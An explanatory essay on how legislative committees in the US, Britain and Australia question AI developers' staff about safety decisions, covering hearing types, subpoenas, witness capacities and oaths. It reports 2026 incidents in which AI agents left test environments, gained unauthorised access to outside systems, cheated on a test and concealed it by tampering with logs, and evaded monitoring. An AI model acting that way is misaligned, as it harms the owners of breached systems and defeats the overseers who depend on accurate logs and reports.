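# How legislatures question AI developers' technical staff on safety decisions

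## Legislative committees and the safety decisions of AI developers

A legislative committee is a small group of legislators who handle one area of policy for the whole chamber. Committees examine bills, question ministers and officials, and investigate events that may call for a new law. In 2026, committees of the US Congress turned to the safety decisions of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Safety decisions are choices to train, test, release, restrict or pause a model, or to report on it, in view of its risks. The technical staff who build, test, monitor and secure the models have much of the knowledge behind these decisions, but legislatures did not write their witness rules with such employees in mind.

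Two disclosures by AI developers in July 2026 soon prompted legislators from both parties to write to the companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops open-source AI models and tools. Nine days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

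### Making law and investigating

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts US congressional hearings into four types: legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation. Confirmation hearings, which consider presidential nominees, are not relevant here. In legislative hearings, committees gather information on the subject of a bill, which may not have been drafted yet. In oversight hearings, they review how the executive branch carries out policy. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing by public officials, or by private people and companies whose activities may show the need for a new law.

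An AI developer is not part of the executive branch, so its employees will mostly appear before a committee in a legislative or an investigative hearing. In a legislative hearing, the committee wants to learn what the witness understands about a subject, such as how developers test models for hacking ability. In an investigative hearing, the committee examines what the witness's own employer did. Investigative hearings are more likely to be adversarial, and the witness is more likely to be under oath and under subpoena, a formal order to attend.

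In practice the types overlap. Each chamber has one set of rules covering them all, and the Congressional Research Service notes that investigations may lead to legislation. While senators were demanding facts about the July AI incidents, other members were already drafting bills on compulsory incident reporting and independent testing. An engineer who explains how long it took to notice a breach is therefore giving evidence relevant to a bill as well as to the event.

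Other legislatures separate examining bills from holding inquiries more clearly. In the British House of Commons, public bill committees examine bills and select committees hold inquiries. The Australian Senate gives each subject area one committee for legislation and another for inquiries.

In Congress, a committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides what the committee investigates and how. In August 2026, nineteen House members, led by two Democrats, asked the Speaker to arrange immediate hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they could not order the hearings themselves. Democrats will hold the chairs when they take control of Congress in 2027. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), AP expected this change to give AI regulation a new opening.

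### How a committee gets information

Most inquiries start with a letter. On 31 July 2026 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned about how rigorously the company secured and monitored its test environments, and about its apparent failure to notice the activity as it happened. These are matters for a security team, but the letter went to the chief executive, as such letters do. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in the same way in September.

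A letter leaves a public record of the legislators' questions, but the company decides how to answer them. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the senators' inquiries with an emailed statement that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. In another letter, 23 House members complained to Anthropic that it had not released the relevant logs. Its chief executive had not responded publicly by the time MeriTalk reported on the letter.

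The subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. In a briefing, company staff explain something in private to members or their aides, normally without an oath or a transcript. The company can send the engineer who knows the subject, and the engineer can say "we don't know yet" without making headlines. But if two people remember the briefing differently, there is no record to check, and other members and the public learn only what somebody chooses to repeat. A transcribed interview is also private but produces a word-for-word record, which makes it more serious for everyone involved.

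A public hearing leaves the fullest record. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* sets out the House of Representatives' rules for hearings. Witnesses should, as far as practicable, submit a written statement in advance and summarise it only briefly aloud. The committee publishes the statement, if it can, at least 24 hours before the witness appears. Witnesses from outside government also supply a curriculum vitae and declare certain public and foreign funding, as well as any position, such as director, officer or adviser, in an organisation with an interest in the subject. The chair may put witnesses under oath, and they may bring a lawyer to advise them of their constitutional rights.

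Committees can also hear evidence in closed session. A House committee must then keep that evidence closed unless it votes, with a majority of members present, to release it. Some witnesses appear in both closed and public settings. In early December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared before lawmakers once in private and once in public on a matter of chip security.

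After a hearing, members can send further questions in writing, which are called questions for the record in Congress and usually questions on notice in Australia. The written answers normally join the published record. They are useful for technical matters because a witness can look up a figure instead of guessing. However, lawyers and communications staff often draft or edit the replies, and a reader cannot tell which sentences came from the person who ran the test.

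### One model from training to release

To use any of these forms well, a committee has to know whom to ask about what. The best guide is the developer's safety framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, how capable a model must be before extra protections apply, and how the company makes decisions. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework as voluntary, but such documents have acquired legal weight because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them for their own rules, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

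OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each step from measurement to decision. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so details may change. The two supervising bodies described below, an advisory group and a board committee, still appear in OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

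When OpenAI trains a new model, the first safety decision is what to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For each field, staff write a threat model, which describes how a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, approves the threat models. Technical staff then build or adopt the tests. Some tests are automated, and staff decide in advance what score would indicate that the model may have reached a danger level. Others, which OpenAI calls deep dives, use human experts, laboratory studies or outside assessors. Staff run the capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request,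 because refusals would hide what it can do.

OpenAI next compares the test results with two written thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route. Technical staff compile the scores and their caveats in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgment and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

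In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development, and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not classified the model as Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections, so whether it had to halt Astra depended partly on whether "cannot rule out" counts as Critical. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 on its legal duties, OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. A committee that wanted to know why some work on Astra continued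 would need one witness on what the tests found and probably another on how the company interpreted its own rule.

The third decision concerns safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access to trusted customers. Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes how harm could occur, which safeguards address each risk, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include a public acknowledgement and no meaningful increase in overall risk. The advisory group can therefore face, in the same week, a largely technical question about how much risk remains and a policy question about whether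 a competitor's conduct should change the standard.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. The advisory group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints its members for one year at a time, and they cannot block a decision by withholding their advice. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. An evaluator who tested a model may therefore know nothing about why the company released it, and the executive who approved the release may be unable to explain the measurements. The company also commits to documenting the reports that go to the advisory group and the group's reasoning, so an investigator can ask for those records.

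Developers release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's tests, results and safeguards to the public. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the scope of its testing and its reasoning for the release, but it may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. A system card is therefore a good starting point for preparing questions, but a poor substitute for the internal reports.

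The last decision in the chain, whether to report an incident, arises only if something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Response teams assess how serious it is and look for the cause, and the company then determines whether the law requires it to report. Responsibility for this decision is harder to assign to a person, because the framework's account of incident reporting names no officer who makes it. The framework does make one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and another for compliance in the EU.

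Other developers have different arrangements, so committee staff have to learn each company's titles and paperwork separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, has been able to request such a review since April 2026.

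### The five-minute round

House Rule XI gives each committee member who wants it five minutes to question each witness. An older guide, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, adds that in practice the five minutes usually cover the whole panel. With four witnesses, that leaves 75 seconds for each, including the questions. By custom, the chair then calls on a member of the other party, who may well change the subject. Senate committees set their own time limits.

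When a committee member asks an evaluator whether a model was below the danger threshold, a truthful answer covers which tests the team ran, on which version of the model, how hard it tried to draw out the ability, and what score it had set beforehand. The answer also has to say what the result leaves open, which is a lot at OpenAI. The company says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot prove that it has. The member only has time for a yes or no. A careful witness who insists on the qualifications will look evasive, and a witness who wants to avoid the question can fill the time with genuine qualifications.

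Complaints about short questioning rounds predate AI hearings. In *Strengthening Oversight Investigations*, Townsend and Bean (2021) told a House committee that short rounds make it hard for members to get answers and cause abrupt changes of topic. Both had worked on congressional staffs, Bean for nearly thirty years as an investigator and counsel. They proposed giving the chair and the senior minority member at least 15 minutes each with every panel, and every other member ten minutes. They cited a Supreme Court nomination, where each senator had 30 minutes, and impeachment hearings that opened with 45 minutes for each side. This is weak evidence, since advocates of the change chose the two examples, both were high-profile, and neither depended on technical evidence. Still, it is plausible that short rounds cause the problems they describe, and the effect should be greater when the second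 question depends on the answer to the first.

House committees can already do much of this without a new rule. A committee can, by motion or by committee rule, give selected members up to an hour of extended questioning, split equally between the parties, and let its staff question a witness for up to an hour in total. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record from 2021–22 shows one committee sitting at a round table, with up to 30 minutes of questions per witness and no strict division of the time between them. When the House Judiciary Committee planned to have its lawyers question the Attorney General for an hour, the Justice Department called the conditions "unprecedented and unnecessary"; Co-Equal (2019), a group that supports congressional oversight, answered that House committees had a long history of letting staff question witnesses. The case for staff questioning is stronger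 in a hearing on model tests, because a staff lawyer who has spent a month studying the Capabilities Report can ask follow-up questions that a member could not get to in five minutes.

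## Whether a committee can make a particular employee attend

Most witnesses attend by invitation, which they can decline without penalty. To compel attendance, a committee has to issue a formal order, called a subpoena in the United States and a summons in Britain and Australia. Committees in all three countries can address the order to a named employee, and the employer has no right to send someone else. The main obstacle is that many of the relevant engineers work in California, where a British or Australian order has no force.

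### The subpoena power of Congress

The US Constitution does not mention congressional subpoenas. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court derived the power to issue them from Congress's power to make laws. A Senate committee was investigating Harry Daugherty's record as Attorney General and wanted evidence from his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. When Mally Daugherty ignored its subpoenas, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that legislators need information to legislate well and that people who have it often do not volunteer it. Mally Daugherty held no public office, so the precedent covers private employees, such as software engineers, as well as officials.

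The Court set limits on this power in cases about suspected Communists. John Watkins, a trade union organiser, answered a House committee's questions about himself but refused to identify people who had left the Communist Party. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court threw out his conviction because the committee had never made clear what it was investigating or how its questions bore on the subject. The Court added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college teacher. He had known that the subject was Communism in education, and the majority gave the government's interest more weight than his.

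An engineer at an AI developer would find it hard to refuse on these grounds. Bills on incident reporting are already in draft, so a question about how long her team took to notice a breach clearly has a legislative purpose, though a question about which of her colleagues vote Democratic would not. Her lawyer might also ask whether the subject falls within the committee's assigned area. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, for example, belongs to a subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which would have to connect a failure in model testing to one of those subjects.

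An employee could not normally ask a court to rule on a subpoena before she had to comply. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an organisation that ran coffee houses for soldiers sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from obtaining its bank records. The Supreme Court refused to intervene because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work. It also held that an inquiry can be valid without a predictable result, even if some lines of investigation lead nowhere. A witness who thinks a subpoena is improper therefore usually has to disobey it and raise the objection as a defence if prosecuted. A large company can take that risk more easily than one of its employees can.

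House rules let a committee or subcommittee authorise a subpoena by majority vote, or delegate the power to the full committee's chair. Senate committees write their own rules, and some require the chair to get the senior minority member's agreement or win a vote. A subpoena often leads to negotiation over dates, topics and alternative witnesses. The committee may accept a substitute but does not have to.

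If the witness still refuses, Congress has three enforcement options. The oldest is inherent contempt, in which the chamber itself arrests and holds the witness. The Senate used it in 1934 against William MacCracken, a Washington lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers, and sentenced him to ten days in jail. Neither chamber has jailed anyone this way since the 1930s.

A chamber can instead vote to refer the witness for criminal prosecution. Refusing to appear is a misdemeanour punishable by one to twelve months in jail. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and its decisions are hard to predict. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. The department declined to charge Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, whom the House had referred over the same inquiry.

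The remaining route is a civil lawsuit, in which a judge orders the witness to comply and can punish further refusal as contempt of court. A federal statute gives the Senate this option against private parties, and the House can authorise a lawsuit by vote. In 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, who had withheld documents. About ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to produce them. The Senate was unanimous and Backpage was unpopular, so a case against an AI developer with good lawyers would probably take at least as long, and a new model may be released and replaced in that time.

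### What changes in January 2027

Members of the minority party have none of these tools (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), but they can write letters. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and a colleague led the August letter to OpenAI, which 29 House members signed.

OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week late. Two days later, Casar (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that the reply was insufficient and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs. He also wrote that the reply revealed significant security errors, including improper isolation of the test environment. Casar's earlier letter had therefore obtained some information, but he could only seek the rest by writing again.

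A week later two senators wrote to Altman on the same day. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, expressed "serious alarm" about new evidence that OpenAI's agents had evaded its monitoring. Hawley, a Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley could call a hearing and seek a subpoena under his committee's rules, but Blumenthal needed Republican votes to do either.

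Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, with at least 258 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* reports that their committees can then compel executives to testify or hand over internal documents under threat of prosecution. Casar has called for AI companies' chief executives to testify under oath. House subpoenas from the outgoing Congress lapse when it ends, so the new committees will have to issue their own.

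The threat of prosecution may be weak, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and his Justice Department will decide whether to act on a referral. The department seems very unlikely to charge Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom Arab News describes as one of Trump's closest advisers on AI. If a witness firmly refused to attend, a Democratic committee would probably have to go to court instead and wait for a ruling.

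The new majority does not seem especially interested in engineers either. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue. In the dispute over Nvidia, lawmakers wanted evidence from Huang, two members of Trump's cabinet and the company's general counsel. Those are sensible witnesses for an inquiry into an executive's conduct and the government's response to it, but an inquiry into a safety decision would also need the people who ran the tests.

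### The summons in Britain and Australia

The British House of Commons gives its select committees power to "send for persons, papers and records". A committee usually invites a witness first and issues a formal summons if the witness refuses. It cannot compel members of either house of Parliament to attend. It also cannot punish anyone itself, so it has to report a refusal to the full House, which can declare the witness in contempt.

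The House then has very little to threaten the witness with. Cameron (2016), in *Select committees' scrutiny of the powerful has come a long way*, points out that MPs have fined nobody since the 1660s and imprisoned nobody since the 1880s. In her view they could revive punishment only by passing a new law, which many of them do not want because the courts could then insist on the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Committees rely instead on publicity, which works against a company with a reputation to protect but hardly at all against someone who enjoys the fight.

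In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, refused to give evidence to a Commons committee investigating disinformation, and then ignored an order from the House itself. In 2019 the Committee of Privileges, which deals with offences against Parliament, found him in contempt. The House formally admonished him, less than four months before he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

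The Committee of Privileges concluded that the old powers no longer worked. In 2021 it published a draft bill that would make it a criminal offence to disobey a committee's summons without reasonable excuse, and in 2022, after a consultation, it again recommended legislation. No government introduced such a bill before the 2024 general election. If one became law, an engineer at a developer's London office could be prosecuted for ignoring a summons and could contest it in court, but the law would not help a committee compel her colleagues in San Francisco to attend.

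In Australia, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows either house of the federal parliament to imprison a person for up to six months for an offence against it, or to fine a person up to A$5,000 and a company up to A$25,000. If a house orders imprisonment, its warrant must describe the offence so that a court can check whether the conduct could amount to one. The federal parliament has imprisoned only two people, a newspaper owner and his journalist, both in 1955.

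These penalties are badly matched to an AI developer, because a A$25,000 fine is trivial for the company, while six months in prison would be a disaster for an employee. If a company tells an engineer in its Sydney office not to attend, she bears most of the legal risk for the company's decision. A committee that wants to put pressure on the company would do better to summon one of its Australian directors.

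### When the engineer lives abroad

An Australian committee might want to question an engineer in San Francisco who tested a model that later caused harm in Australia, while her employer offers its head of policy instead. The committee can insist on the engineer, but it cannot enforce a summons in California. Congress would face the same problem with a British researcher in London. Its power to compel testimony from American citizens abroad is less settled, because a federal statute lets courts order them home to testify but does not mention congressional committees.

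Without enforcement, a committee may still get a witness from a company, but the company may choose who attends. In 2018, after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, the House of Commons committee that Cummings had defied invited Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook instead offered a choice of two senior executives and sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer. The committee counted about 40 questions that he had not answered properly, and its chair warned that it would summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the country.

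Zuckerberg testified to the US Congress and met leaders of the European Parliament, but he never appeared before the British committee. In November the committee held a hearing with legislators from eight other countries, and Facebook sent a policy executive in Zuckerberg's place. The committee later wrote that Zuckerberg had shown contempt towards Parliament, but the statement had no legal consequence.

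The same committee had more success with a foreigner who came to London. Ted Kramer, the head of a small American software company that was suing Facebook, was carrying internal Facebook documents from the lawsuit. The committee sent the Serjeant at Arms, the Commons' security officer, to his hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents after a warning that he risked a fine or imprisonment. A summons can therefore work on a visitor who believes the threat, but a committee cannot rely on the engineer it wants to question visiting the country.

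Australian senators met the same limit in 2026. After the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to the country's Medicare health system, a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres wrote to Altman and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking them to appear. Both companies declined to attend the 1 October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). OpenAI said its executives could not appear at such short notice. A person familiar with the matter gave the same reason for Anthropic, which asked for another date.

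The excuse had some merit. The invitation had arrived late the previous week, for a Thursday hearing across the Pacific, and OpenAI was already sending its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. AAP's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also sent representatives to Australia by then. The Australian parliament as a whole therefore got witnesses within a week, although the companies chose a hearing that suited them. A chief strategy officer can explain what OpenAI wants from Australian law, but he would need a good briefing from the security team to explain how an agent got into Medicare.

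### Refusals within reach of a subpoena

On 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing in Washington on attacks by AI agents. It invited Altman, who declined, according to Hawley's account in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Distance does not explain his absence, because he lives in the United States and a subpoena could have reached him. Nor was he avoiding politicians altogether, since *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had been due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the week after the July disclosure.

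The senators heard from five people outside the company instead. Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The other two were a law professor and an executive from an industrial security company.

Painter gave the senators a lot of technical evidence. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

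But Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that one of Hawley's written questions was why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of rogue activity. That was a safety decision, and an outside investigator can reconstruct it only from records and interviews that the company provides. Casar complained to Altman that the investigators had received just six days of supervised access and could not themselves rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. A member of OpenAI's security team could have told the subcommittee what the team saw on the day and whom it told.

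*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. The hearing was still worth holding because it put Painter's findings on the public record, but it depended on written answers due the next day to explain why OpenAI acted as it did.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify at the New York City Council's hearing on AI risks after the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, threatened them with subpoenas, according to Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta*. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops the Grok models, did not respond, so Menin subpoenaed it. A city council can investigate only matters that concern the city. However, the Council could go to a state court if the company disobeyed, as Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026)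 reported a week before the hearing.

SpaceXAI did not appear on 5 October. The Council then gave formal notice that it would ask the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court, to enforce the subpoena. Two days later, before any judge had ruled, the company agreed to testify, as Menin told reporters in TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. The timing suggests that a credible threat of enforcement persuaded the company when the subpoena alone had not, though SpaceXAI also had business in the city and bad press to worry about.

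The Council gained more from its threat than from the witness's testimony. It had called for Musk or another representative, and on 16 October SpaceX sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior director of global government affairs, who appeared by video link. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that she avoided a question about the dismissal of a former employee who had given evidence, and that Menin called her testimony not credible. SpaceX had still done what the Council asked, because an order for "another representative" lets the company choose, and companies tend to choose people whose job is to talk to governments.

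### Naming the engineer or letting the company choose

The best reason to name a particular employee is that she has first-hand knowledge of the events. A representative can only repeat what colleagues have passed on, and may not know what they left out. In February 2018, before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook's British policy director told MPs that the firm did not have Facebook users' data, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that an academic had passed it such data. Whatever the policy director himself knew, someone who had handled the matter in 2015 would have been a better witness.

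An Australian Senate committee on AI made a similar complaint in 2024, criticising large technology companies for their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions, as TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports. Its chair was particularly annoyed by an answer from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The company was asked how users in 2007 could have consented to the training of AI models that did not yet exist, and it replied that it could not speak to what people did or did not know, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon, Meta And Google "Exploiting" Oz User's Data To Train AI*. This exchange gives only limited support for calling an engineer, who could have described which posts Meta collected but would have known no more than the company's witness about what users understood in 2007.

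But compelling a junior employee to attend may be unfair. A 27-year-old evaluator who ran one set of tests did not decide to release the model and may have argued against it. If she testifies under oath on television, the public will identify her with that decision. Cameron raises a related concern about British civil servants, whose attendance ministers largely control. She writes that business leaders often bring large teams of lawyers, while an official who answers frankly may anger the minister who can ruin her career. A junior engineer's position is closer to that official's than to Altman's.

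An engineer who knows the hacking tests thoroughly may know nothing about biological risks or monitoring. Committee staff who choose a witness from a system card's list of authors can easily pick the wrong person. The company knows who did what and can prepare a witness to cover several teams' work. But even a senior technical witness may be unable to answer everything, as the list of questions left over from Schroepfer's appearance showed.

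I think the case for naming particular people is strongest for senior executives. The executive who approved a release has authority, legal advice and a salary that reflects the responsibility, and nobody else can fully explain the decision. Below that level, a committee would usually do better to describe whose knowledge it needs, for instance "the person who led the cybersecurity tests of this model", and let the company propose a name. If the company offers a government affairs director instead, the committee can reject the offer and name the engineer itself.

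Compelling a junior employee to attend makes sense when the documents suggest that she saw something her superiors dispute or cannot describe. A committee cannot compel an engineer who is abroad, so it has to bargain with the company. The engineer can testify by video, so travel is no excuse for refusing, and a company that wants to sell its models in the country has some reason to agree. The committee should use that leverage to get the person who ran the tests, even if the chief executive would be a more famous witness.

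## In whose name the witness speaks and what the oath covers

An engineer who tells a committee that a model stayed inside its test environment may mean that she watched the logs, while the company's head of strategy, saying the same thing, probably means that somebody told him so. Both can be telling the truth under the same oath, so committee members need to establish on whose behalf each witness speaks and how the witness knows the answer.

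### Four capacities

Suppose a model has broken out of its test environment and a committee wants to know what happened. A fact witness testifies to what she saw, did or knew, such as that she received an alert at 3 a.m. and stopped the test at 5 a.m. A representative witness gives the organisation's answers, including on matters outside his own knowledge, such as when anyone at the company first noticed the breakout. An expert witness offers an opinion based on specialist knowledge, such as whether a better-built environment would have held the model. People who speak only for themselves can describe their experience and say what they think, but they cannot commit anyone else.

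Former employees usually appear in their own names. Some gave evidence to the House of Commons committee that published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressures and contracts that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers told the same MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The former employees were describing their experience before they left, and the developers were making a promise about the future, so the accounts do not necessarily conflict.

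A head of testing can speak in more than one capacity within a single answer. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply to trials in US federal courts, help to distinguish these capacities. Under Rule 602, a witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence that she has personal knowledge of it. Rule 701 lets an ordinary witness give an opinion if it rests on her own perception, helps the court and does not depend on specialised knowledge. Rule 702 covers expert opinions, which do depend on such knowledge. The party that calls the expert must show that the opinion will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

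An engineer might say that a model broke into nine of twelve test machines. She counted them, so her testimony satisfies Rule 602. If she adds that her manager looked worried when he saw the result, Rule 701 probably allows it. If she then says that the model would have broken into all twelve with more attempts, she is giving an expert opinion, and a judge would want to know how many attempts she had studied and whether her method of projecting from them had worked before. She may well be qualified to give that opinion. But if she says that the company released the model because a competitor was about to launch, Rule 602 applies again, and she needs to have been present for the decision or read the memo.

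Legislative committees are rightly exempt from these court rules, because members considering a bill want forecasts, second-hand reports and opinions on matters no one has observed yet. But this also means nobody stops a witness who drifts from what she measured to what she supposes. A member can get much of the benefit of the rules by asking "How do you know that?"

### Preparing the company's witness

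Courts have long dealt with companies that send the wrong person to testify. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can question witnesses under oath before the trial, in a deposition. Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party name an organisation, rather than a person, as the witness. The party must describe the topics "with reasonable particularity", and since 2020 the party and the organisation have had to discuss them in good faith. The organisation then chooses one or more people to speak for it, and they must testify about everything on those topics that it knows or can reasonably find out.

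The chosen person may have had nothing to do with the events, so the company has to prepare him by having him read the documents and talk to the people who were there. The drafters introduced the rule in 1970 to stop what they called "bandying", in which one officer after another denied knowing facts that somebody in the company clearly knew. A company that sends an unprepared witness can face the same penalties as one that sends nobody. In *Resolution Trust Corporation v. Southern Union* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against a government agency whose chosen witnesses knew nothing about the subject.

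The other side normally gets up to seven hours with each person the organisation chooses, and it can use the answers against the organisation at trial. But those answers are second-hand, and company lawyers usually help to prepare them. Rule 30(b)(6) therefore leaves the other side free to question individual employees as well. Someone suing OpenAI over the hacking incidents could ask the company when it learned of them, ask an engineer what she saw that week, and compare the answers.

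Congress has no equivalent rule, and neither do the British and Australian parliaments. A committee can list its topics in the invitation, and the company will usually prepare its witness to some extent, if only to avoid embarrassment. But the company has no legal duty to find out what its staff know before the hearing. If its witness knows little, the committee can complain, send written questions or call someone else.

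### Whom Logan Graham represented

The U.S. House of Representatives requires witnesses to declare whom they represent by ticking "Self" or "Organization" on its *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* and naming any organisation represented. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, the Frontier Red Team, completed the form for a hearing on 17 December 2025. Two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee had invited him to the hearing, which covered quantum computing, AI and cloud services. He testified about a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted. On the form, he named "Anthropic, PBC" as the organisation he represented. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit.

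Graham therefore appeared as a representative, although much of the interest in him at the hearing came from what he had learned from his own work. The form has no box for that combination, and it would suit an engineer under subpoena even less. If she ticked "Self", she would appear to be speaking independently of her employer, and if she ticked "Organization", readers could mistake her account of one night's work for the company's official position.

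The form's question about positions in interested organisations is more informative. It covers fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act on an organisation's behalf, and Graham wrote "N/A". An executive who had approved a model's release would probably have to answer yes, so committee staff can use the entry as a rough guide to whether the witness leads a team or has authority over the company.

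Graham wrote that Anthropic had received no federal grants or contracts related to the subject of his testimony. He added that it had unpaid agreements with a US government centre and the UK AI Security Institute, under which they test its models before release. The House rule covers money related to the subject of the hearing, which was considerably broader than the espionage campaign, so his answer does not show whether Anthropic had other federal contracts for AI work. None of the entries covers how the witness prepared, so a committee has to ask if it wants to know which colleagues he consulted or which test reports he read himself.

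### What a witness answers for

An oath binds the person who takes it, and so does an affirmation, which is the same promise without the religious element. Under US federal law, a witness commits perjury by stating under oath something material that she does not believe to be true. A statement is material, roughly, if it could influence the committee's work. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

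A separate statute on false statements carries the same maximum penalty in most cases and does not require an oath. It applies to congressional investigations and reviews, so it can cover a private briefing or a written answer as well as testimony. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under it in 2018. He had sent two congressional committees a written statement that understated how long Trump's company had pursued a tower project in Moscow. It is less clear whether the statute covers an ordinary hearing on a bill, so the chair has a reason to put witnesses under oath there too.

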